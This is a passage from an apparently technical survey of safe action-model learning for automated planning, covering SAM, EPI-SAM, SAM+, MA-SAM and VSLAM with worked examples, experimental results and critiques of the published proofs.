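No record shows both values, so PI-SAM learns nothing about refrigeration and keeps *move* unavailable. But the records together are enough to work out whether *move* depends on it. The second shows that driving does not make a truck refrigerated, and the third shows that driving does not make a truck unrefrigerated. Driving therefore leaves refrigeration unchanged, so the truck in the third record was already refrigerated when it set off. Trucks of both kinds have driven successfully, so neither value is a precondition.

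Extended PI-SAM (EPI-SAM), from the same paper, makes such inferences. To test whether a literal could be a precondition of an action, it assumes that the literal was true every time the action was taken and looks for a contradiction. It first finds the actions that cannot change the literal. An action belongs to this group if the log shows the literal true after one use of the action and false after another. EPI-SAM then carries known values of the literal backwards across these actions. If a value contradicts one in the log, the assumption was wrong and EPI-SAM deletes the precondition.

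To learn effects, EPI-SAM uses whole stretches of a trace in which a literal is hidden. If the literal is false at the start of a stretch and true at the end, at least one action in the stretch made it true. The last action cannot have made it false, and if an earlier one did, a later one must have made it true again. EPI-SAM writes these conclusions as clauses, much as E-SAM does for parameters that share an object.

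### Planning for every remaining possibility

The clauses may leave several possibilities open. Suppose a depot's gate is closed, an operator presses a red button and then a green one, and the gate is then open. The log does not show the gate's state between the two presses. Other records show people pressing the green button with the gate open and with it closed, but not what happened next. So the green button has no precondition concerning the gate, and four combinations of effects remain. If the green button opens the gate, the red button may open it, close it or do nothing, but if the green button does nothing, the red button must open the gate.

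EPI-SAM passes this uncertainty to a conformant planner, which looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal under every remaining possibility. The learner adds a hidden fluent for each statement of the form "this literal is an effect of this action", and uses the clauses to specify which combinations are possible at the start. Each action then has conditional effects that depend on the hidden fluents. Here the planner can return the plan "press red, then green", which opens the gate in all four cases, although neither button is certain to work alone. If the agent can watch the gate while acting, a contingent planner can produce a branching plan that presses red first and presses green only if the gate is still closed.

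EPI-SAM's learning stage takes polynomial time, longer than PI-SAM's by a factor of up to the number of actions. That time excludes conformant planning, which is generally harder than classical planning.

Le and colleagues prove that plans from EPI-SAM are safe. They also state that no safe algorithm can solve a problem that EPI-SAM cannot, but the gate provides a counterexample. Suppose the log contains only the first record, and the gate is the only thing that changes. Green might require an open gate, if red had opened it, or a closed one, if red had not. EPI-SAM keeps both conditions, so green can never be pressed and EPI-SAM finds no plan for opening the gate. But pressing red and then green with the gate closed is certain to work, because it repeats what the log shows. EPI-SAM misses this plan because it learns preconditions and effects separately, and so loses the fact that if green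 needs an open gate, red must open it. The published proof treats each action's preconditions separately and does not cover such cases.

### Experiments with hidden values

Le and colleagues tested PI-SAM on ten benchmark domains against the earlier learner FAMA, which also accepts incomplete traces. They hid values at random so that the log showed 30% or 10% of them. (The paper calls these figures masking probabilities, but its results make sense only if they are the shares that remain visible.)

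With 30% visible, PI-SAM's models allowed between 83% and 100% of the valid transitions in the test traces and no invalid ones. FAMA's models allowed between 80% and 100% of the valid transitions, but in seven of the ten domains they also allowed some invalid ones. In Transport, 23% of the transitions FAMA's model allowed would have failed. With 10% visible, FAMA allowed slightly more of the valid transitions than PI-SAM in three domains and slightly fewer in two. Le and colleagues set the number of traces at the point where FAMA's results began to decline or it reached its 60-second limit, so the comparison does not show how FAMA would do with more time.

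The experiments did not include the full EPI-SAM, because measures computed one state at a time do not suit a conformant problem. A simplified version without the safety guarantee allowed up to three percentage points more of the valid transitions than PI-SAM. The experiments did not test planning with the learned models, so they do not show how many problems a planner would solve using either algorithm's model.

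Le and colleagues also counted how many transitions each learner needed to get the preconditions right:

| Domain | SAM, everything visible | PI-SAM, 30% visible | PI-SAM, 10% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| Npuzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |

In theory, the number should grow about 11-fold with 30% of the values visible and 100-fold with 10%, and the results are close to this. However, the last column is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where PI-SAM allowed every valid transition in Hanoi after a single trace with 10% of the values visible, even though traces in that domain average only 31 steps.

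A learner can sometimes recover a lifted STRIPS model from sequences of actions alone, without observing any states. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) extends this recent result to traces with partial information about both actions and states, and characterises when a learner can recover a model equivalent to the true one. PI-SAM offers a different kind of guarantee, which requires only that the visible values in the traces be correct, but its model may allow the planner to do very little.

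### Why random outcomes rule out exact prediction

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) describes a robot that fetches coffee on a rainy day. Without an umbrella, the robot gets wet with probability 0.9 each way. Its goal is to deliver the coffee and stay dry.

When outcomes are random, a robot that leaves without an umbrella and stays dry could still get wet the next time. SAM's second rule, that a literal that is false after an action cannot be one of its effects, therefore does not hold. More data does not restore the rule, since even a thousand dry trips could be luck. But a learner can still establish that getting wet is unlikely, so it can bound a plan's chance of success.

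*Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) presents SAM+, a learner for actions with random outcomes. SAM+ learns preconditions exactly as SAM does, because an action's real preconditions still hold whenever it is successfully executed. Any action the model allows is therefore certain to be executable, and only its outcome is uncertain. The planner looks for a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent may reach, instead of a fixed plan.

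### Intervals for probabilities

For each action and literal, SAM+ looks at the *n* recorded transitions in which the literal was false beforehand, and counts the *k* in which it became true. It ignores transitions in which the literal was already true, because they cannot show whether the action would have made it so. It then computes an interval for the probability of the effect:

| Observed outcome | Interval |
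|---|---|
| The literal sometimes became true | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) |
| It never became true | from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n |
| It always became true | from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1 |

Here δ′ is the accepted probability that a single interval is wrong. The second row uses the same calculation as the bound for unseen actions. An effect with probability *p* fails to appear *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn), and this upper bound equals δ′ when p = ln(1/δ′)/n. The third row follows by symmetry. (The paper misprints the condition for this row, so that it tests transitions in which the literal was already true.) By the union bound, setting δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|) makes all the intervals right with probability at least 1 − δ.

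In Juba and Stern's example, the robot leaves without an umbrella in three traces and gets wet on the way out in one of them. With δ′ = 0.1, the estimated probability of getting wet is 1/3 ± 0.71, which covers every value from 0 to 1. A hundred copies of each trace shrink the margin to 0.07, but the interval is then about 0.26 to 0.40, far from the true value of 0.9. This happens because three equally common traces do not reflect how often the robot really gets wet. With more realistic frequencies, where it gets wet on the way out in 895 of 1,000 trips, the estimate is 0.895 ± 0.04.

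The intervals are therefore valid only if the log is a fair sample of what happened. Keeping only the runs that reached their goal did no harm for SAM, but it would be a serious mistake for SAM+. For example, a log containing only the trips on which the robot stayed dry would yield a narrow interval just above zero for the probability of getting wet.

### What SAM+ guarantees

For each policy, the planner computes the lowest chance of reaching the goal that the intervals allow, and it chooses the policy for which this is highest. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the policy's real chance of success is at least this high. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic in two ways, because the data may produce intervals that miss the true probabilities, and the policy may fail to reach the goal even when they don't.

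Small uncertainties about individual effects compound over a plan. Suppose the log contains 1,000 runs in which the robot takes an umbrella and always succeeds. The domain has five fluents and seven actions, so a 90% chance that all intervals are right requires δ′ = 0.1/70. Each effect that always occurred then has a probability of at least 0.9934, and each change that never occurred has a probability of at most 0.0066. The route takes five steps with five fluents each, so the guaranteed success probability is 0.9934²⁵, or about 85%, even though the route never actually fails.

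SAM+ also has a counterpart to approximate completeness. If the policies that produced the traces reach the goal with probability *p*, then with enough traces the planner's policy succeeds with probability at least *p* − ε. Both probabilities are averages over the distribution of problems, so *p* can be low because some problems are unsolvable or because the demonstrators were bad at solving them. If half of 2,000 recorded runs used an umbrella and the other half almost always ended with the robot wet, *p* is about 0.5, and the theorem guarantees hardly more than 0.5 − ε. The planner would do much better, since the intervals clearly show that using the umbrella is more likely to succeed.

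The number of traces that the theorem requires is very large. If the demonstrators take *L* steps on average, it is

m ≥ 4096 |A|²|F|³L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

For the coffee domain with L = 5 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ traces. By the calculation above, about 3,500 runs with the umbrella would raise the guarantee for that route to 95%. The formula gives a much larger number because, like the 2017 bound, it has to hold for every distribution. Juba and Stern report no experiments that would show how many traces SAM+ needs in practice.

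Few planners accept intervals, so Juba and Stern also describe a version for PPDDL, the usual extension of PDDL to probabilities. It replaces each interval with its midpoint and adds preconditions that forbid actions wherever an interval is too wide. The model may overestimate a policy's chance of success, but by a factor of at most 1 + ε, and the completeness guarantee weakens to p − 3ε. In the example with 300 trips, using the midpoint oddly gives the robot a 1% chance of acquiring an umbrella by leaving the office without one, because the data cannot rule this out.

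### Effects that occur together

SAM+ assumes that, given the state and the action, each effect occurs or fails independently of the others. Without a restriction like this, a model needs a separate probability for every possible next state from every state, and the number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of fluents. The coffee domain would need 6,944 probabilities, compared with at most 70 under independence.

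The independence assumption fails for many ordinary actions. Suppose that loading a package fails one time in ten and leaves everything as it was. The package then ends up on the truck 90% of the time and stays on the ground 10% of the time. A model with independent effects gives an 81% chance of a proper loading, a 9% chance that the package is in both places, and a 9% chance that it is in neither. The model is too pessimistic here, but it would be too optimistic about a plan that needs at least one of two effects that fail together.

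Deng and Juba (2023), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, replace independence with the assumption that each action has only a few possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of fluents. *Load* has two outcomes: either both facts change or neither does. A learner cannot just count how often each outcome occurs, because two different outcomes can look the same in a state where some of the facts they produce already hold. Deng and Juba's algorithm needs polynomial time and a polynomial number of traces if a constant limits the number of outcomes per action. It allows an action only in states where its model of the outcomes is accurate, and it is guaranteed to be approximately complete. In the 2023 workshop version, Deng and Juba wrote that this class covers the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning, but in the version published under the same title at the Conference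 on Learning Theory (Deng and Juba, 2026), they wrote "many benchmark domains".

### Wrong values

Missing values in a log are easy to identify, but wrong values look like correct ones. A single wrong value can cause SAM to permanently delete a real precondition. One remedy is to delete a precondition only if it is false in many records, which requires an estimate of how many false readings noise alone would produce.

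Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, studied this problem for conjunctions, the form that preconditions take in SAM. In their first setting, noise flips every fact independently with the same unknown probability ν. They found an algorithm that learns conjunctions whenever ν is below one half. The shared rate helps because every real precondition then appears false in the same fraction ν of successful executions. A literal that is actually false in a fraction *q* of them appears false more often, in a fraction ν + *q*(1 − 2ν).

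In their second setting, every fact has its own unknown noise rate, so this baseline is no longer available. Suppose 5% of the successful deliveries of frozen food list a truck without refrigeration. It could be either that refrigeration is necessary and the database mislabels 5% of the trucks, or that the labels are right and the deliveries work without it. Both explanations produce the same log, however long it gets. A safe learner has to keep the precondition in case the first is true. If the second is true, the learner then rules out 5% of the deliveries that would have worked, so it cannot achieve an ε below 5%. A learner can still be safe by allowing very little, but it cannot combine safety with approximate completeness for small ε.

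Goldman and Sloane proved that this kind of noise is nearly as harmful as errors chosen by an adversary. No algorithm can tolerate a noise rate above 2ε, even if it is allowed to err in both directions. Efficient algorithms exist when the separate noise rates, or upper limits on them, are known, so calibrating the sensors can make a decisive difference.

Their theorem concerns isolated examples, but traces sometimes contain more information. If a sensor errs independently at each reading, a fact that no action changes will appear to change between readings, and the learner could estimate the noise rate from these apparent changes. This does not help with errors that persist throughout a trace, such as a wrong label on a truck.

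### Probabilistic learners without a guarantee

Other learners accept noise or gaps and return the model that seems most likely. NOLAM, by Lamanna and Serafini, does this for noisy traces. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, which learns from images that may hide part of the scene, along with the actions and a full description of the final state. For each action and fluent, it estimates the probabilities of four roles: the fluent is uninvolved, it is a precondition that stays true, the action makes it true, or the action requires it and makes it false. NeSyAM samples whole sequences of states that obey the STRIPS rules and adjusts the probabilities to fit the images and the final state. If the gripper is hidden in one image, this therefore matters less when later images show where the block went.

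In six visual domains, the fluent was a precondition or effect of the action in 90 action-fluent pairs and uninvolved in another 101. NeSyAM identified all 90 with complete images and, on average, more than 88 when parts of the images were hidden, while the earlier learner ROSAME-I fell from 87 to between 61 and 68. But NeSyAM correctly recognised only about 24 to 36 of the 101 uninvolved pairs. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from successful traces, which cannot be used to distinguish real preconditions from coincidences. SAM keeps both as preconditions, which can only make its model too strict. NeSyAM assigns the role it estimates to be most likely, and its mistakes include false effects, which make the model predict states that never occur.

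## Several agents acting at once: MA-SAM

The learners described so far attribute every change between two recorded states to a single action. When several agents act between two recorded states, it can be impossible to tell which of them caused a change, even if the log is complete and error-free.

In 2026, Mordoch and colleagues extended SAM to such logs with Multi-Agent SAM (MA-SAM). Their example is an online shop where the learner must work out what each customer action requires and changes, for instance to build a bot that tests the site. In one step, customer 1 buys item 1, customer 2 rates item 2 and customer 3 browses item 1. Afterwards, item 1 is in customer 1's cart, item 2 has a rating from customer 2, and the fact browsed(item 1) has become true. Going by the fact's name, browsing seems to have caused the last change, but buying an item might also mark it as browsed.

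A joint action is what all the agents do in one step, and some of them may do nothing. A learner could ignore every step in which more than one agent acts, but this may discard most of the log. It could also treat each joint action as one action of a single agent and apply SAM. Mordoch and colleagues call this method SAMoJA, for "SAM over Joint Actions". If each of ten agents can take one of five actions or do nothing, there are about 60 million joint actions, and SAMoJA can use only those that occur in the log.

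MA-SAM instead learns the preconditions and effects of each agent's actions separately. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Black-Box Agents by Learning Action Models* (Mordoch, Portnoy and colleagues, 2022) had already done this for agents that take turns. It merged the agents into one "super agent" by making the agent's name a parameter of each action, and then used SAM. The learned models were enough to solve nearly all test problems in ten benchmark domains.

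### Assumptions about joint actions

MA-SAM keeps SAM's assumptions, including complete observations and injective binding. It also assumes that the log records which agent took which action and that simultaneous actions do not interfere. Without interference, each action requires only its own preconditions, no action's effects contradict another's preconditions or effects, and a joint action's effects are the individual effects combined.

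This excludes many kinds of teamwork. In *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, Boutilier and Brafman (2001) describe two agents who carry blocks to another room on a table. If both lift at the same time, the table rises with the blocks on it, but if only one lifts, the blocks fall off. No fixed list of effects for "lift my side" is correct in both cases.

If any combination of actions might interfere, a safe learner can allow only joint actions it has seen. Mordoch and colleagues point out that a limit on how many actions a conflict can involve would help. For example, if every conflict is between two actions, a learner that has seen every pair among three actions succeed can also allow all three together. Effects that occur only when agents act together, like the rising table, would still have to appear in the log.

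The actions in a joint action need not happen at the same moment. Mordoch and colleagues note that a monitoring system may check the shop's state only at fixed intervals, so successive actions look simultaneous. This is harmless only if each action was already possible at the start of the interval. Suppose one agent opens a depot's gate and another drives a truck through it before the next check. The gate was closed in the last recorded state, so the learner would conclude that driving through does not require an open gate, which would make its model unsafe.

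### Narrowing down the causes

An action is relevant to a fact if its arguments include all the objects in that fact. The fact that item 1 is in customer 1's cart involves both the customer and the item, so only customer 1's purchase can have caused it. Buying and browsing are both relevant to browsed(item 1), but customer 2's rating is not, because it concerns item 2.

MA-SAM adapts SAM's three rules as follows:

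1. If a literal is false before a joint action, it is not a precondition of any relevant action.
2. If a literal is false after a joint action, it is not an effect of any relevant action.
3. If a literal is false before and true after a joint action, it is an effect of at least one relevant action.

The third rule produces clauses like those in E-SAM, but the alternatives are different actions. In the shop example, the clause is "buying marks an item as browsed, or browsing does".

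Mordoch and colleagues use abstract actions to show how a second observation can resolve such a clause. The same reasoning works in the shop. In the first record, one customer buys an item while another browses it, and the item becomes browsed. In the second, one customer buys an item while the other does nothing, and the item remains unbrowsed. By rule 2, buying does not mark items as browsed. Unit propagation then removes buying from the clause, which leaves browsing as the cause. The two records can come from different traces because the rules apply to each transition separately.

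In the paper's version of the example, both actions end up with no preconditions. This is a slip, because the fact was false before both records, so the algorithm keeps its negation as a precondition. In the shop, the model would allow customers to buy only items that nobody has browsed, until a record shows someone buying a browsed item.

### Actions with unresolved effects

With only the first record, MA-SAM would leave both buying and browsing out of its model. It includes an action only if, for every parameter-bound literal, it has confirmed that the literal is an effect, ruled it out as an effect, or kept it as a precondition. In the last case, a missed effect is harmless for the same reason as in SAM.

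Mordoch and colleagues prove that the resulting model is safe. The learned preconditions include the real ones, and for every action in the model, each real effect is either a learned effect or a learned precondition. Since simultaneous actions do not interfere, a model that is safe for each agent is safe for all of them together.

An additional record can remove an action from MA-SAM's model, whereas more data can only make SAM's model more permissive. Suppose that in every purchase so far, the item had already been browsed. The model then allows purchases of browsed items. In the next record, one customer buys an unbrowsed item while another browses it. Since this item had not been browsed beforehand, MA-SAM deletes that precondition. But it cannot determine whether buying also marks an item as browsed, so it removes buying from the model.

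This step is more cautious than safety requires. The earlier model, which allowed purchases of browsed items, is still safe after the new record. MA-SAM could keep the unresolved literal as a precondition instead of dropping the action. So the published version of MA-SAM, unlike SAM, does not always return the most permissive model that is provably safe.

### Macro-actions in MA-SAM+

If two actions always occur together, no record will ever show which of them causes their common effect. The planner could still use them together, since the combination is certain to work. MA-SAM+, from the same paper, adds such combinations to the model as macro-actions. (In classical planning, this word usually means a sequence of actions, but here the actions happen at the same time.)

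MA-SAM+ first runs MA-SAM and keeps all the actions that it was able to learn separately. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. For each clause that involves a dropped action, form a macro-action from all the actions in the clause. Also form one for every union of these sets.
2. Merge the parameters that must refer to the same object for the effect in the clause to be the same.
3. Give the macro-action all the preconditions of its component actions.
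4. Go through every clause that mentions one of the components. If the macro-action contains all the alternatives, add the literal to its effects. Otherwise, require the literal to be true beforehand, so that the uncertain effect cannot change anything.

In the shop example, the macro-action is buy-and-browse(?buyer, ?browser, ?item). It has one item parameter because both customers must choose the same item, and its effects include browsed(?item). After planning, the program replaces the macro-action with the two original actions.

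Mordoch and colleagues prove that this model is safe too, but forming every union can take a long time. MA-SAM's running time grows linearly with the number of agents, actions and transitions. The worst-case bound for MA-SAM+ includes the number of actions raised to the power of the number of agents. With five actions, this factor is 25 for two agents and about 9.8 million for ten. If MA-SAM resolves every clause, however, there are no macro-actions to add.

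### How many traces any safe learner needs

Mordoch and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of traces that a safe learner needs for approximate completeness. Let there be *k* agents with N_A actions each, N_F fluents, and at most κ agents acting in any step. In the worst case, every safe learner needs a number of traces on the order of

(1/ε) · (N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) + ln(1/δ))

where C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ of the *k* agents. The constants in the published proof contain arithmetic slips, but these do not affect how the bound grows.

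The proof uses an artificial domain that resembles a control room. Each operator has N_A buttons. Every button lights its own lamp and also switches off all the alarms, but the learner does not know this. In the problems relevant to the proof, one alarm is on, and the goal is to have it off with a particular set of κ lamps lit and all other lamps dark. The only possible plan is to press exactly the κ buttons for those lamps.

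If the log never shows this set of buttons being pressed while this alarm is on, every record is consistent with a model in which none of the κ buttons affects the alarm. Whenever operators pressed a different set and the alarm turned off, that set included another button that may have been responsible. A safe learner can't rule out this model, so it finds no plan. To solve most problems, the log must include most combinations of buttons with most alarms. Only a fraction 4ε of the problems have such a goal, which gives the factor 1/ε.

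For a fixed κ, the bound is polynomial in the number of fluents, actions and agents, but if all the agents can act at once, it is exponential in the number of agents. For example, ten operators with five buttons each have 50 possible presses if they act one at a time, 1,125 combinations if two act together, and about 9.8 million if all ten do. In the worst case, the learner must still observe most combinations, even under the assumption that actions do not interfere. That assumption helps when actions also occur separately or alongside different actions, because the learner can then tell their effects apart.

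With a single agent, the lower bound becomes (1/ε) · (N_F · N_A + ln(1/δ)), since the learner must observe each button with each alarm. Juba and colleagues proved an upper bound for SAM that grows in the same way. SAM's sample complexity is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, so no other safe learner can guarantee approximate completeness for every domain and distribution with substantially fewer traces.

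SAMoJA has an upper bound that is exponential in the number of agents, whereas MA-SAM has no upper bound. If every purchase in the log coincides with someone browsing the same, previously unbrowsed item, MA-SAM will never include either action, however many traces it receives. SAMoJA would learn the combination as one action.

Macro-actions solve this problem, but the paper proves no upper bound for MA-SAM+ either, and its published procedure can fail in a similar way. Suppose there are two customers, and one always browses an unbrowsed item while the other either buys or rates it. This produces two clauses, one for each pair of actions. The macro-action for buying and browsing contains every alternative in the first clause, so its effects include that the item becomes browsed. It doesn't contain rating, which is one of the alternatives in the second clause, so step 4 also requires the item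 to be browsed already. The same happens to the macro-action for rating and browsing. A macro-action with all three actions would work, but two customers cannot carry it out. The planner therefore has no way to get an item browsed, although the log contains many examples of this happening. The extra precondition is unnecessary because the clause that the macro-action fully contains already guarantees the effect, so the algorithm could omit it.

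### Experiments with MA-SAM and MA-SAM+

Mordoch and colleagues tested MA-SAM on seven domains from a 2015 contest for multi-agent planners, which Štolba, Komenda and Kovacs describe in *Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)*. They added a new domain inspired by the video game Overcooked, in which two agents move around a kitchen, chop vegetables and serve meals. The baseline was SAM, which ignored all steps with more than one action. They did not test SAMoJA.

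The planners that generated the training plans produce one action at a time, so the experimenters merged compatible actions into joint actions. Even after merging, only one agent acted in between 76% and 98% of the steps. To make the logs harder to learn from, the experimenters added a dummy fact and two dummy actions that switch it on and off, and inserted one of these actions into each step with probability 0.65. The dummy fact involves no objects, so every action is a possible cause when it changes. They also added the dummy fact to the goals of some randomly chosen problems.

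The table shows how often the learned models allowed an action where it occurred in the test traces, after the largest number of transitions the paper lists for each domain.

| Domain | Training steps with one action | Transitions | SAM: valid uses allowed | MA-SAM: valid uses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10% | 70 | 38% | 86% |
| Depots | 13% | 30 | 37% | 87% |
| Driverlog | 10% | 80 | 45% | 93% |
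| Logistics | 12% | 100 | 55% | 99% |
| Rovers | 15% | 1,000 | 59% | 86% |
| Satellite | 34% | 70 | 32% | 85% |
| Sokoban | 29% | 95 | 25% | 75% |
| Overcooked | 32% | 800 | 65% | 91% |

MA-SAM's models contained many surplus preconditions, but most of them rarely blocked valid actions. In Logistics, only 66% of the learned preconditions were in the true model, yet the learned model allowed 99% of the valid uses of actions. Many surplus preconditions hold automatically whenever the action is possible. For example, an agent that can pick up a block is not already holding it.

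The experimenters also measured coverage, giving the planner Fast Downward 15 minutes per problem. It solved no test problems in Blocks, Satellite or Sokoban with SAM's models, but solved many with the other two learners' models. MA-SAM+ had its clearest advantage when data were scarce. With ten transitions in Depots, MA-SAM+ reached 73% coverage and MA-SAM 0%.

In some domains, coverage fell as the learners received more data. MA-SAM's coverage fell to 0% in Blocks at 50 transitions. At 45 transitions, its model had allowed the action *stack* only when the dummy fact was true. A later record contained *stack* together with the dummy action that switches this fact on, and MA-SAM removed *stack* from the model because either action could have caused the change. MA-SAM+ lost 45% of its coverage in Satellite between 20 and 30 transitions. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that additional macro-actions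 can make planning too slow.

In Rovers, both new learners stayed below 40% coverage. Almost every goal requires sending data, and the actions that do this have five or six parameters, so they have many candidate preconditions, which the learners can only eliminate through varied observations.

These experiments provide little evidence about large teams acting at the same time. Excluding dummy actions, steps contained between 1.01 and 1.24 actions on average, and never more than two. In a separate test on Rovers without dummy actions, Mordoch and colleagues varied the number of agents. MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ performed about equally well, and they outperformed SAM mainly with four agents. With two agents, 94% of the steps contained only one action, so SAM could use nearly the whole log. With 16 agents, the planner solved no test problems using any of the three learners' models.

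## Keeping a safe and an optimistic model together: VSLAM and NOAM

SAM and its extensions learn only from actions that worked. An agent that is allowed to try actions that might fail can keep a safe model alongside an optimistic one, which allows any action the evidence doesn't rule out. Each failure then shows where the optimistic model was wrong.

### A limit on failures or a limit on refusals

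Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, studied how many failures an optimistic agent needs before its plans become reliable. They found that an agent cannot learn general STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience alone. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, in *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning*, compare the difficulty to guessing a password. If a machine has 20 switches and will start only when they are in one of their 2²⁰ settings, each failed attempt rules out a single setting. The agent may therefore fail more than a million times.

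Walsh and Littman give two ways around this. One is to limit the number of preconditions. If the machine depends on at most two switches, there are only 801 possible preconditions, and each failure of an optimistic agent eliminates at least one, so the agent fails at most 800 times. The other is to have a teacher provide a solution trace on request. A trace of one successful start shows a setting that works, however many switches matter.

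Stern and Juba's theorem limits refusals instead. Suppose a depot receives 10,000 orders. With a safe model and ε = 5%, no plan fails, and on average at most about 500 solvable orders go without a plan. An optimistic agent with a limit of 800 failures eventually stops failing, but the limit does not determine when. Mehta and colleagues point out that they cannot bound the time to convergence for this reason. The last failure may come after thousands of successful deliveries, when an order first requires a rarely used action.

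Mehta and colleagues also explain why an agent that learns by itself should prefer an optimistic model. If the model wrongly allows an action, a plan will eventually use the action and fail, and the agent can correct the model. If the model wrongly forbids an action, the agent never tries it and may never discover the mistake. A safe learner wrongly forbids many actions and depends on someone else's traces to correct these mistakes.

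### Version spaces

In 1982, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described a way to track the version space, which is the set of all hypotheses that fit the given examples. If the hypotheses can be ordered from strict to permissive, a learner needs to store only the strictest and most permissive ones that fit, because every hypothesis between them fits too.

Aineto and Scala apply this idea to action models in an algorithm called VSLAM. For each action, it stores the boundaries of two version spaces, one for preconditions and one for effects. For preconditions, the lower boundary is the strictest consistent set, and the upper boundary contains the weakest consistent sets, of which there may be several. For effects, the lower boundary is the smallest consistent set and the upper boundary is the largest. The lower boundaries start as they do in SAM, and the upper boundaries start with no preconditions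 and every literal as an effect.

VSLAM updates the boundaries after each recorded attempt:

| Record | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Delete from the strictest set every literal that was false before the action. Discard every weakest set that contains such a literal. | Add to the smallest set every literal that became true. Delete from the largest set every literal that was false afterwards. |
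| Failure | If a weakest set held before the attempt, replace it with versions that have one more literal. Take these literals from the strictest set, using only those that were false before the attempt. If the strictest set itself held, discard it. | No change. |

Suppose a truck leaves a depot through a gate, and the states record three facts: whether the gate is open, whether the driver has a pass, and whether the truck is loaded. In the true model, driving out requires only an open gate, and the gate closes behind the truck. The log contains one success and one failure:

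1. The gate is open, the driver has a pass and the truck is loaded. The truck drives out and the gate closes.
2. The gate is closed, the driver has a pass and the truck is empty. The attempt fails.

| | Strictest preconditions | Weakest preconditions | Smallest effects | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the success | open, pass, loaded | none | closed | closed, pass, loaded |
| After the failure | open, pass, loaded | open; or loaded | closed | closed, pass, loaded |

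The driver had a pass, so the lack of one cannot have caused the failure. The action must therefore require an open gate, a loaded truck or both. Six sets of preconditions and four sets of effects remain, so 24 models of the action are consistent with the log. The order of the records does not affect the result.

### What each model can prove

The safe model has the strictest preconditions and the smallest effects, and it is the same as SAM's. In this model, the truck can leave only if all three facts hold.

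The upper boundary yields a complete model, which allows every transition that at least one consistent model allows. Ordinary STRIPS actions cannot express this, so Aineto and Scala use actions with alternative preconditions and several possible outcomes. In the example, the truck can leave if the gate is open or the truck is loaded. The gate then closes, and the driver may also acquire a pass, the truck may become loaded, or both. These extra outcomes are absurd, but they are consistent with the log because the driver already had a pass and the truck was already loaded at the start of the only successful trip.

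The safe model allows driving out in one of the eight possible states, and the complete model forbids it in two. The other five are undecided. Only new observations in undecided states can change the preconditions, so Aineto and Scala suggest that an agent concentrate its learning there. In a similar, earlier procedure by Mehta and colleagues, the agent plans a route to a state where its model predicts several outcomes for an action, then executes the action to see which one occurs.

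Aineto and Scala prove that no model certain to be complete allows less than theirs, just as no provably safe model allows more than SAM's. A plan in the safe model will work, and if the complete model has no plan, none exists. If only the complete model has a plan, the agent cannot be sure from the records that any plan will work, so it has to gather more data or take a risk.

Without a complete model, a planner's failure to find a plan is only statistical evidence. Stern and Juba calculate how strong it is. Suppose 90% of problems are solvable and the safe model solves 95% of those. The planner then finds no plan for 14.5% of all problems, and almost a third of these do have a solution. If μ is the share of solvable problems, keeping this error rate below γ requires

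ε ≤ γ(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − γ))

For γ = 5% in this example, ε has to be below 0.6%. (The published formula has 1 + γ in the denominator, which makes it slightly stricter than necessary.)

The complete model cannot always prove a problem unsolvable when the records are enough to do so, because the problem may still have a plan in that model. The safe model is one of the consistent models, so any plan that works in all of them also works in the safe model. The complete model is not a consistent model, because it can give an action a different outcome each time. For example, it may allow a plan in which driving out loads an empty truck on one trip and leaves it empty on the next, although no consistent model allows both.

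As Aineto and Scala note, the complete model also helps to judge the quality of a safe plan. Its cheapest plan never costs more than the cheapest real plan, so if the safe plan costs 12 and the cheapest plan in the complete model costs 10, the safe plan costs at most 2 more than the optimum.

### Convergence and collapse

Suppose a third record shows an empty truck leaving through the open gate without a pass. VSLAM deletes the pass and the load from the strictest preconditions, discards "loaded" as an alternative, and deletes both facts from the largest effects. The boundaries now coincide, so VSLAM can report that it has finished learning this action, which requires an open gate and closes it. SAM would have the same model but could not detect that it was final.

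If the true model has the assumed form and the records are correct, the last hypothesis left in a version space is the true model. Aineto and Scala write that the safe and optimistic models both converge to the true one given enough demonstrations. The demonstrations must include failures if the action has any preconditions, because successes never strengthen the weakest set of preconditions.

For some actions, the safe and optimistic boundaries never converge. SAM's model of *move* requires that the truck is not already at its destination. No record can remove this surplus precondition, so the boundaries for *move* stay apart, even though the safe model allows every possible trip.

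A version space can also become empty. Suppose that after the third record, a driver finds the gate open and still cannot leave. The only remaining precondition held, so no hypothesis is consistent with the failure. Either a record is wrong or the true model lies outside the assumed class, for example because the exit also has a barrier that no fluent describes.

An empty version space shows that some assumption was wrong, but not which one. The assumptions can also be wrong when the version space still contains hypotheses. A log that contains only successful actions can reveal contradictory effects, such as a gate that closes after one trip and stays open after another, but it can never reveal a missing precondition. In the earlier SAM example, the closed road would show up in the log only after a truck had tried to use it.

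### VSLAM on four domains

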